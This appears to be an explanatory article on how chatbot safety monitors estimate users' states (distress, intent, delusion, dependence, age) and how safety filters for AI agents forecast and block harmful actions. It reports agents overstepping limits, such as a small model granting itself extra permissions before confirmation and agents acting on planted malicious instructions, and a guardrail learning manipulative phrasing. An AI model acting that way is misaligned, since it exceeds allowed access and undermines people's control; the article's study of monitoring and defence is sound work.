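*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an audit of mental health chatbots, provides contrary evidence. A language model rated each exchange separately, and the average of these ratings closely tracked ratings of whole conversations. A chatbot that behaves badly throughout a conversation will do so in many single replies, so averaging the ratings is a reasonable way to compare chatbots. However, an average can hide an exchange whose meaning depends on what came before, and the paper acknowledges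 that its method does not measure that effect.

Scores also depend on whether a test judges whole conversations or single messages. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement between its safety system and human annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but less agreement on the turn at which risk first appeared. A test that scores every message separately would count an alarm one turn late as an error.

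### A model that adapts by itself

Chatbots already receive the conversation, so a well-trained one might notice a user's state and adapt without a separate monitor. Peart and colleagues tested six models in more than 7,400 scripted conversations. Each scenario had five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends. Three community mental health support workers helped write the signs, and two of them set the minimum acceptable response. The user either mentioned all five signs in the last of 21 messages or mentioned one every fifth message while asking for help with everyday tasks.

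Spreading out the signs weakened every model's response. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. The two Claude models declined less, with Claude Sonnet 5 dropping from 68% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 from 97% to 87%. Spreading out the signs hardly changed what the support workers expected. The researchers ran the models without the system prompts and safety classifiers that companies add to their products, so the test fairly measures what training achieves by itself but not how the finished products perform.

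Deng and colleagues found no similar effect in their everyday tasks. Combining all of a user's messages into one made seven models safer and nine less safe. Each conversation had only three or four user messages, all about one task, so there was less unrelated material between the clues.

The same study also offers evidence for relying on the model. In another test of four models, the researchers kept the final request the same and changed the history. All four advised the user to go ahead more often when the history showed that the earlier risk had gone. A filter that receives only the final request could not make that distinction. On the full set of 195 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each handled about 92% safely, although Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 55% safely, and the weakest model 3%.

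A monitor can therefore add much less to the best models than to the weakest, at least when the relevant facts are in the conversation. If the person in crisis asks only the nurse's question, even a better-trained model cannot determine which of them is asking.

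## Estimating the state of the user

A monitor has access to what people type and when, but not to what they feel, believe or plan, so it can tell a nurse from a person in crisis only through indirect evidence. A fact about a person belongs to the user state only if changing it would make the same output safer or more dangerous. For example, a plan to hurt a neighbour qualifies, but a favourite band rarely does.

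Some of these facts change within minutes and others over years. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, simulate users whose state at turn *t* is

$$s_t = (c_t,\; z_t^{\text{stable}},\; z_t^{\text{transient}}).$$

Here $c_t$ tracks the conversation, including unresolved goals. The stable part holds values and background constraints, and the transient part holds mood and current concerns. The simulation uses this record to write the user's messages and, in a separate step, well-informed replies. The researchers then trained chatbots on those replies without showing them the record, and the chatbots' scores for following users' preferences rose by 27 to 41 percentage points in a separate test. The researchers know the simulated users' state because they created it, but they caution that its fields are "not measurements of a real user's mental state".

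### Five kinds of state

Monitoring mostly concerns five kinds of user state, which need different evidence.

| User state | How fast it changes | Useful evidence | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary distress | Minutes to days | What the person has written recently | A sad story, or a question on behalf of a friend |
| Intent to harm | Hours to months | Plans, targets and preparation, often across conversations | Crime fiction, history, an angry joke |
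| Growing false beliefs | Weeks to months | The same belief at different times, and the reaction to contrary facts | Role-play, or an unusual but harmless theory |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Weeks to months | Use over time and its effect on friends, sleep and work | Heavy use for a job |
| Age | Fixed by date of birth | Documents, account details, patterns of use | A teacher with a pupil's interests and timetable |

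One message can express distress, but it can hardly show that a belief is growing. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so a monitor would need evidence of how the person reacted to disagreement. Dependence is even harder to detect because much of the evidence lies outside the chat. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a warning pattern of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT can count a user's messages, but it has evidence of neglected friends only if the user mentions them.

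Researchers do not always separate emotional dependence from delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests chatbots on simulated users, defines emotional dependence as treating the AI as the main or only source of emotional support. Yet its instructions to raters also list "intense emotional attachment to the AI" as an example of delusional content. A lonely person who knows the chatbot is software needs different help from someone who thinks it is alive, but a monitor trained on such labels might not distinguish between them.

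A state is also different from a diagnosis. A hopeless message late at night may justify a gentler reply, but it does not show that the writer has depression, and someone diagnosed with depression may be well today. Anthropic states that its chatbot Claude is not intended to diagnose any medical condition. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" to the popular "AI psychosis" because it names a symptom without suggesting a diagnosis. Their classification of chat messages has a separate category for users who say they have a mental disorder.

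The topic a user raises is one clue to their state, but it is a weaker clue when people in other states often raise the same topic. A nurse or a novelist can discuss overdoses without being in danger, and someone who is in danger may ask only who could look after a dog.

### From clues to a probability

Suppose that 0.2% of users are at risk, which is close to OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The odds are then 1 to 499. Suppose also that half of the people at risk mention not sleeping, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The remark is five times likelier in real cases, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

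$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{at risk})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{not at risk})}.$$

The odds rise to 5 to 499, a probability of about 1%. Two more signals of the same strength, if they are independent, each multiply the odds by 5 again, raising them to 125 to 499, or about 20%. Signals are independent if, once we know whether someone is at risk, one signal makes the others no more or less likely.

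If the user instead writes "I can't sleep" three times in one evening, the probability stays near 1%. Someone who has said it once is likely to repeat it whether or not they are at risk, so the repeats add almost no evidence. A monitor that multiplied the odds by 5 each time would overestimate the risk about twentyfold.

Many clues about a user's state are partly redundant. Poor sleep, exhaustion and missed work may all come from depression, but they may also all come from having a new baby. Treating them as independent would exaggerate the risk, and counting only one would discard information.

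The ratio in the formula is the signal's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, that is 80% divided by 5%, or 16, which raises a risk of 0.2% to about 3%.

Silence is also evidence, but it is usually weak. If a user never mentions sleep, the odds are multiplied by 0.5/0.9, which lowers the risk only from 0.2% to 0.11%. Evidence also loses value with age, at a rate that depends on what is being estimated. A message from March is weak evidence of someone's distress in June, though it may still be a good clue to how old they are.

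### Notes carried between conversations

A system can use a warning sign from an earlier conversation only if it has a record of it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says the notes are not a general memory for personalising replies.

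Suppose the person in crisis writes on Monday about wanting to die and on Wednesday asks only the nurse's question. ChatGPT can't tell the two users apart on Wednesday without a summary of Monday's conversation. The summary allows it to withhold the details and guide the person towards help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long the model should use it.

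OpenAI reported these gains in safe responses:

| Internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These are relative gains on deliberately difficult tests, and OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A 50% gain could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, though the earlier rate could not have been above 67%, since the new one cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the notes. Because the notes cover previous conversations, they probably contributed little to the gains within a single conversation.

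The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI does not say who or what gave the scores. The lower accuracy score is a concern because errors can persist. If a note attributes a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist who wrote them, ChatGPT may treat the novelist warily in later conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, but that average is a poor measure of the effect on the few people whose notes are wrong.

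A note can also make one piece of evidence look like several. If ChatGPT reads a note from Monday in three later conversations, it still has only the evidence from Monday.

### Monitoring distress and intent

OpenAI uses both software and people to judge whether users intend harm. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff then consider the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. The company says it uses staff because software may detect worrying signals without fully capturing intent. Its criteria for the most serious cases allow for users who never state a target, a means and a time, so reviewers may have to infer a plan from scattered remarks.

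Some of these estimates also affect ChatGPT's replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises an OpenAI post of October 30, 2026, which says that when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT is to become more cautious with information someone could misuse. The post also describes fixation on violence, or on seriously harming someone, as a sign to look for. Fixation is a pattern over time, so a single question about a massacre should count for much less than a month of such questions.

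Anthropic runs a small classifier on active conversations in its Claude.ai app. It flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm, so it is partly a topic detector. A flag brings up a banner with links to human support. Detecting the topic may be enough for a banner, since a novelist can ignore it and a person in crisis who presents their situation as fiction still gets the links. The same flag would be poor evidence for anything more intrusive.

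*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini chatbot responds to two levels of concern about a user. If a conversation suggests that the user needs mental health information, Gemini shows a help panel. If it suggests suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows a one-touch link to a crisis line. The link stays available for the rest of the conversation, even if the user changes the subject and later messages contain no sign of distress.

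Google has also trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. This training may help even without an estimate of whether a belief is growing. OpenAI has written detailed guides to signs of psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, and uses them to train ChatGPT and track how it responds. Neither company describes a monitor that follows one person's beliefs over several weeks.

### Predicting age

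Age is the only state in the table that a document can verify. Most users never provide one, so ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists account age, typical hours of activity, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age among the signals. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. These signals can overlap. For example, school holidays may change both the hours and the topics of chats for pupils and teachers alike.

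OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced in August 2026 that OpenAI automatically gives users it estimates to be under 18 a version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. It also applies these protections when it is unsure of a user's age. Predictions can change, so an account may move to the teen version after months in the adult one. An adult can reverse the decision by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, after which OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

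Little has been published about the errors of ChatGPT's age-detection system. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. If that means 12% of minors, its recall was 88%, and about 12 million of an estimated 100 million underage weekly users would have been classified as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults are stuck in teen mode and that some complain that proving their age invades their privacy, but it doesn't give the share of adults misclassified. Recall means little without this false-alarm rate, since a system that classified everyone as a teenager would have a recall of 100%.

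More data on the accuracy of age prediction may not arrive soon. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to including error rates.

In an outside test for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Testers cannot easily reproduce a real teenager's long-term habits, so the result does not estimate the overall share of teenage users that ChatGPT identifies. But a plain statement of age is unusually strong evidence, and OpenAI's own rule is to choose the safer version when in doubt.

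Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. If someone says in a chat that they are younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes it if the review confirms this. Anthropic has also described work on a classifier for subtler signs that a user is under 18. Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, also needed to identify minors when it decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Character.AI's age model uses login information, activity on the platform and signals from third parties, with selfies and identity documents as further checks.

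### Who decides what the user felt?

To test a monitor's estimates of distress, researchers need to know which users were distressed. Usually someone judges this by reading the chat. That judgment is based on the same text as the monitor's estimate, so both can be wrong about the user in the same way.

Researchers often measure how consistently people label with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

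$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each mark a random 10% of messages as distressed will agree on 82% of messages. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. These reports, together with journalists' corroboration of real-life events in some of the cases, gave unusually strong reason to think that the participants had come to harm. A Gemini model labelled each of the 391,562 messages, with the three preceding messages as context. Most of the 28 categories required a score of at least 7 out of 10 for a label to apply, and those about harm required at least 9.

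To check the model's classifications, three raters judged each message in a sample of 560. Agreement (kappa) was 0.61 among the raters and 0.57 between the model and the raters' majority judgment. The raters were study authors who knew the categories well, so outsiders might agree less. Two researchers also reviewed every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages (85%) but only 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). These figures measure precision. Recall is unknown because the reviewers saw only flagged messages.

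*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports how well a language model identified messages that endorse a delusion, judged against the majority view of three people. On users' messages, the model had a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, so a third of its flags were wrong by that standard. It did better on the chatbot's messages, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 82%. People also agreed less about users' messages than about the chatbot's, so the majority view is itself an uncertain standard for judging users.

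Clinical training does not remove disagreement about a user's state. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters labeled messages for a test of safety rules for mental health chatbots. One labeled 18 messages as crises and the other 26. They differed systematically because they had answered two questions of definition differently, both of which a clinician later settled in writing. Switching raters changed one miss rate from 15.4% (2 of 13 cases) to 5.6% (1 of 18), even though the monitor was the same. Both rates are based on few cases.

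In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians reviewed 75 conversations between chatbots and simulated users at possible risk of suicide. They agreed only 48% of the time on how well the chatbot had detected the risk. A language model judge, which the paper describes as an early version, was more lenient, giving the top rating in 88% of its judgements, compared with 46% for the clinicians.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement among people |
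|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Features of users' and chatbots' messages | Kappa 0.61 |
| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Whether a user's message endorsed a delusion | Kappa 0.53 |
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | How well a chatbot detected risk | 48% exact matches |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Whether a chatbot's reply was desirable | 71% to 77% |

The bottom two rows concern the chatbot's behaviour. Clinicians could agree that a reply was kind and safe while disagreeing about how ill the user was, so OpenAI's figure doesn't show that they can recognise distress in a chat. The percentages also can't be compared with kappa, because they include agreement by chance.

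Researchers who simulate users can label each user's state in advance. For *Lost in Delusion*, the researchers set each simulated user's level of distress and delusion, and two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated messages without seeing the surrounding conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) similarly used clinicians' ratings of 90 simulated conversations. If the ratings match the settings, the messages convey the intended state to a trained reader, but real people in that state may write quite differently.

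Questionnaires could provide evidence from outside the chat. Moore and colleagues consulted two clinical rating scales when drafting their categories, but their survey asked participants for demographic details, an account of their experience and their logs. A short questionnaire at the time of a conversation would give a more direct label for distress, although a person who hides distress from a chatbot might also hide it on a form.

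### Fiction, silence and other languages

A novelist drafting a suicidal character's monologue can produce dozens of alarming sentences in an hour. A monitor should not treat these sentences as independent evidence about the user, because they all come from the same character. Recognising that source is difficult. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and they still list misclassifications. *The Dynamics of Delusion* excludes stories, jokes and hypothetical remarks from its definition, but applying that definition still requires recognising them.

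A fictional setting makes danger less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people in crisis also write about themselves as characters. Chapter drafts and questions about pacing would be better evidence that the user is a novelist than the word "story". A company can sometimes avoid estimating intent by setting the same limits for every user, though novelists then lose some detail. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced limits on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks that apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking.

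A monitor can also miss people who hide their distress. If they mention sleeplessness no more often than anyone else, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and their estimated risk stays at 0.2% however many messages the monitor reads. Euphemisms have a similar effect if the monitor does not recognise them. A safety summary helps only if the person was more open in an earlier conversation.

A chatbot can get new evidence about a user's state by asking questions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* varies both the simulated user's risk and how much the user discloses, to distinguish a chatbot that misses hidden danger from one that ignores an explicit statement. It is also difficult to judge how well a chatbot asks questions. In the earlier VERA-MH trial, the model judge matched clinicians on only 41% of conversations when rating how effectively the chatbot had probed for suicide risk.

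The system may not recognise clues to a user's state when the user writes in a language it handles poorly. In Meta's test of its content filter Llama Guard 4, recall was 69% in English and 43% in seven other languages, with false-alarm rates of 11% and 3%. If a distress monitor had the same error rates, an alarm in the other languages would be about 14 times as likely for someone at risk as for someone not at risk, compared with about 6 times in English, so it would be stronger evidence. But the monitor would miss 57% of the people at risk in those languages, compared with 31% in English.

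A lower threshold for those languages could catch more people, but choosing it requires labelled conversations in each language. Moore and colleagues excluded logs in other languages from their study. OpenAI consults clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, but its 2025 and 2026 accounts of ChatGPT's responses to distress give no results by language. Anthropic's banner can direct people to helplines in more than 170 countries, but only if the classifier first recognises what they have written.

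## Predicting consequences and correcting course

Even with full information about who is asking, a monitor would still have to predict what the AI's answer would lead to. Control engineers have worked on similar predictions for decades, for machines such as aircraft and robots. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a self-driving car that approaches stopped traffic at high speed. If the car accelerates, it doesn't crash immediately, but a moment later it is too close to avoid a crash, so a useful monitor has to intervene while the car can still brake in time.

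Engineers use the term "safety filter" for a monitor that, unlike a content filter, forecasts whether a safe way forward would remain after each proposed action. If none would, the monitor replaces the action with a safer one.

### Four items and two removals

Suppose a shopping agent's cart holds items costing $30, $25, $20 and $15, for a total of $90. The customer's budget is $40, and the agent can remove two items before checkout. The margin is the budget minus the total at checkout, so a negative margin means overspending. This table gives the best margin still possible after each first removal.

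| Removed first | Left in cart | Best second removal | Total at checkout | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 item | $60 | $25 item | $35 | +$5 |
| $25 item | $65 | $30 item | $35 | +$5 |
| $20 item | $70 | $30 item | $40 | $0 |
| $15 item | $75 | $30 item | $45 | −$5 |

Removing the $15 item makes overspending unavoidable, because only two pairs of items cost $40 or less and both include it. A check on the current total would not reveal the mistake. The removal brings the total closer to the budget, and although the cart is still over budget at $75, it would also be over budget after the best first move, which leaves $60.

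A safety filter tracks the best margin the agent can still achieve, which it can calculate by working backwards from checkout. At the start, that margin is +$5. Removing the $15 item would change it to −$5, so the filter blocks that step and removes the $30 item instead. It doesn't need to block removing the $20 item, because the agent can still finish exactly on budget, and a customer who wants the $25 item can keep it.

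### Adding the person

The customer in this example does nothing, but Bajcsy and Fisac's model includes a person who also acts and whose beliefs and intentions the AI can only estimate.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shopping example |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | State of the world | The cart and the customer's bank balance |
| $z^{H}$ | The person's hidden state | What the customer wants and expects to pay |
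| $z^{AI}$ | The AI's own estimate of the situation | The agent's internal record of the page and the conversation |
| $\hat{A}^{H}(z^{AI})$ | Actions the person might plausibly take | Adding another item before paying |
| $F^{AI}$ | Failure set: the estimates in which the AI judges that something unacceptable may have happened | Over budget at checkout |
| $\ell(z^{AI})$ | Margin: distance from failure, negative inside the failure set | Budget minus total |

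The safety value function gives the best margin that the AI can guarantee from its current estimate $z_0^{AI}$:

$$V(z_0^{AI}) = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \; \min_{\hat{\pi}^{H}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t^{AI}).$$

Here $\pi^{AI}$ is a policy, or rule for choosing the AI's actions, and $\hat{\pi}^{H}$ is a rule for the person's actions. Read from right to left, the formula takes the moment closest to failure, the worst behavior by the person that the bounds allow, and the AI policy that does best against such behavior. The AI can guarantee that it avoids failure if and only if *V* is zero or more.

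The answer can depend on the assumed bounds. In the shopping example, only the margin at checkout counts, and the original cart has a value of +$5. If the customer might add a $10 item just before paying, the value falls to −$5, and the agent can no longer guarantee a total within the budget.

The filter has three parts. The fallback policy selects actions only to avoid failure and ignores the task. The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still avoid failure after the AI's proposed action. The intervention rule allows the action if it passes this check and otherwise substitutes another, such as the fallback policy's choice. An AI that always followed its fallback policy would be safe but of little use, so the filter intervenes only when a proposed action fails the check.

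### What the theorem guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that a system with such a filter never enters the failure set if the monitor correctly finds at the start that the fallback policy can avoid failure, and the person acts within the assumed bounds. The theorem holds because each action that passes the check leaves the fallback policy still able to avoid failure. If an action does not pass, the fallback policy takes over while it can still do so.

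The argument holds however carefully or carelessly the AI chooses its actions. It also holds for a mediocre fallback policy, though the filter then has to intervene earlier and more often. A very bad fallback policy gives no protection. For example, one that always removed the cheapest item would end with $55 in the cart, so the theorem's starting condition would not hold.

The guarantee covers only failures that the AI can detect. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the AI's failure set from the true one, which includes psychological harm that the AI may never detect. Their example is a chatbot that makes a racist remark without detecting its effect on the user, a conversation that would count as safe under the theorem.

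It also covers only behaviour within the bounds. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers might exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly taking a harmful action. That may be sensible for a driver, but it would exclude a person in crisis who intends to harm themselves. If the designer includes such behaviour, the filter has to guard against it in every conversation where the AI cannot rule it out, including the nurse's.

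Finally, the monitor has to correctly predict what the fallback policy can do. In practice, developers would train both, and both would make errors. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out very rare but catastrophic events.

### Building one from text

Pandya and colleagues built a working version called ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail". They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, the simulator returned the margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For each possible action, the model learned to estimate the smallest margin the system would reach if the model took the best available actions afterwards. A negative estimate triggers an alarm, and the action with the highest estimate is the fallback. ReGuard leaves out the worst-case person in Bajcsy and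 Fisac's formula.

In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed along a track with two obstacles. The model received a written description of the car's position and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The researchers first had each system drive by itself.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with full information about the car and track | 85.2% | 13.2% |
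| Model trained to copy that guardrail's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The second and fourth systems differ mainly in the source of their training signal, and more than 37 points separate them. A language model's judgment of whether an action was safe was a poor substitute for information about what would happen. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because GPT-5 had no training for the task and almost no time to reason. The experiment also dates from 2025, so a current model might drive much better.

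ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its driving suggests. It flagged only 56% of unsafe actions, meaning those from which its own fallback policy would fail to recover (this is reported as a true-negative rate of 0.56, because "negative" means a verdict of unsafe). Its false-alarm rate was about 1%. It missed the other 44% because it overestimated its own ability to recover, and the theorem requires that estimate to be right. The error matters most when ReGuard supervises another model, because a missed alarm leaves that model in control. GPT-5 flagged 92% of the unsafe actions but also 98% of the safe ones.

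The shopping test used a simulated shop with a $50 budget and allowed at most five removals from the cart. There were only eight starting carts, and ReGuard and GPT-4o each finished within budget on seven of them (87.5%). The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded on five, so 150 hours of training on a graphics card improved the result by two carts. GPT-4o matched ReGuard without special training, so a general model may already be good enough for simple, familiar tasks.

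### Advising a driver

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise the driver, which was played by another language model. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did something else. ReGuard gave advice when its monitor raised an alarm, which happened at 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second.

| Simulated driver | Reached the goal alone | With ReGuard's advice | Failed alone | With ReGuard's advice |
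|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Responds only to urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

These gains are little evidence that ReGuard could work out where to steer, because the researchers put the correct choice in its prompt to test whether it could phrase the advice persuasively. In a separate test with advice at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 82.4% of runs with the untrained model, which was also given the correct choice, and in 84.9% with ReGuard. With that driver, having the right answer seems to have mattered far more than the training. The training made more difference with the stubborn driver, raising success from 42.9% to 53.3%.

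ReGuard adapted to the stubborn driver by stressing the danger and writing its instruction in capitals. This is welcome when there really is an obstacle ahead. But a system that learns which words make a person comply could also use them for other purposes, and Bajcsy and Fisac list manipulation among the possible misuses of their framework.

### Stopping and recovering

Suppose an AI driver reaches the goal in 30 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 70. A perfect monitor that can only stop the car turns all 70 crashes into stopped runs. The crash rate drops to zero, but the success rate stays at 30% because a stopped car does not reach the goal.

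Pandya and colleagues found this pattern when they used different guardrails to supervise three Llama models. They retrained Llama Guard on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next step would cause a failure, and stopped the run whenever it raised an alarm. The retrained Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails tested, but the models succeeded no more often than without a monitor. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. Llama Guard's low failure rate is also misleading, because the simulation ended at the alarm. A real car travelling at speed would keep moving, and refusing to steer can cause a crash.

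The researchers then paired Llama Guard with a fallback policy, the model that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when driving alone. The success rate hardly improved. Llama Guard had learned to predict only one step ahead, so its alarms often came too late to steer around the obstacle. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, so its alarms were more likely to come while its fallback policy could still help.

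An agent can sometimes correct itself if the monitor lets it try again. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) tested a filter on agents that had to make an authorised change to a file. When an agent proposed a forbidden step, the filter blocked it and asked again, ending the task only at the fourth refusal in a row. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, tended to give itself extra permissions before obtaining confirmation. After a block, it went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Ending the task at the first forbidden step would have prevented this recovery. An even smaller model kept proposing the same forbidden step and never succeeded, with or without the filter.

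*LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts 1,613 refused agent actions from a benchmark of customer service tasks by the kind of fix each required. Correcting the details of the request could fix only some of them. In 534 cases, the agent needed a different tool, and in others it first had to verify the customer's identity or get the customer's approval. Some actions it should not have attempted at all. Agents that did not recover from a refusal solved about 35% of tasks, whether or not the filter had explained the refusal. Explanations helped by increasing the number of recoveries, but they cannot account for all of the filter's apparent benefit, because 35 of the 43 tasks that only the agent with *LEANGUARD* solved involved no refusal.

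### Forecasting without a simulator

Training ReGuard requires a simulator that returns the outcome of every action. Such a simulator is easy to build for a toy car and fairly easy for a shopping cart, but nobody has a trustworthy one for how a lonely person will fare over the next six months. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that building these simulators is an open problem in many areas.

Baheri and Wei use ordinary activity logs instead. Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the agent can write to a folder and whether it has confirmation. The logs show how often each action led from one situation to another. Since the logs are finite, the filter considers every set of probabilities that they do not rule out and calculates the worst case:

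$$\bar{V}_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar{V}_{k-1}(s').$$

In this formula, $\bar{V}_k(s)$ is an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within *k* more steps from situation *s*, $D(s)$ is the set of actions the filter permits, and $C_{s,a}$ is the set of outcome probabilities that remain plausible for action *a*. The filter forbids actions one at a time until the bound for the starting situation falls below a chosen limit. The bound then holds, at a chosen confidence level, for any agent the filter supervises, so a company can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

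The logs need not contain any accidents. In the file test, they came from an agent that had never done anything dangerous. A simpler method assigned unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified the system as risk-free, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an untried action as uncertain and blocks it if it could lead to harm. Baheri and Wei ran seven agents, six of them based on language models, for 150 episodes each and planted malicious instructions in about a quarter of the episodes. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of episodes without the filter, while none of the 1,050 episodes run with the filter ended in harm.

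This is strong evidence for a small, well-defined environment. The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts include everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test this on the logs but not prove it. They also assume that stopping is always safe, which is reasonable for a file system but false for a moving car. To use this method for conversations, engineers would have to reduce a person's state to a few yes-or-no facts, and the logs would have to record what happened after the chat ended.

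A language model can also do the forecasting. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python, a programming language, to get a project running. The change fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version. In their system, a language model predicts in words the immediate and later effects of each proposed action and checks them against written policies. If every option looks too risky, the system explains the risk to the agent, which revises its plan.

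Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one of them, the system also completed up to 21.4% more of the work than guardrails that judge only the current step. That benchmark consists of attacks hidden in web content. The researchers classed all of these attacks as short-term risks, so the improvement isn't evidence that forecasting distant consequences helps.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of forecasting with four models in two environments. In the strictest setting, the system had to check each eligible action against a forecast before allowing it. The table compares that setting with no forecasting.

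| Model | Safety score, office-style tasks | Completion score, office-style tasks | Confirmed safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Mandatory checks improved the safety score of every model on the office-style tasks, though three of the four completed less work. On simulated household tasks, only Gemini had more safe successes. The checks used about 6.3 times as many tokens on the office-style tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. When the forecasts were only advisory, two of the four became less safe on the office-style tasks.

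The forecasts were often poor. Zhao and colleagues found that a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many risky actions, because most actions are harmless. Forecasts also became less reliable further into the future, where a predictive monitor should have its advantage.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted some forecasts, and in some cases the safety gains remained. The agents may have benefited from having to reconsider an action, regardless of the forecast's content. If so, a company could get some of the benefit more cheaply by asking the agent to reconsider. A fair test of a predictive monitor should therefore include a version with meaningless forecasts.

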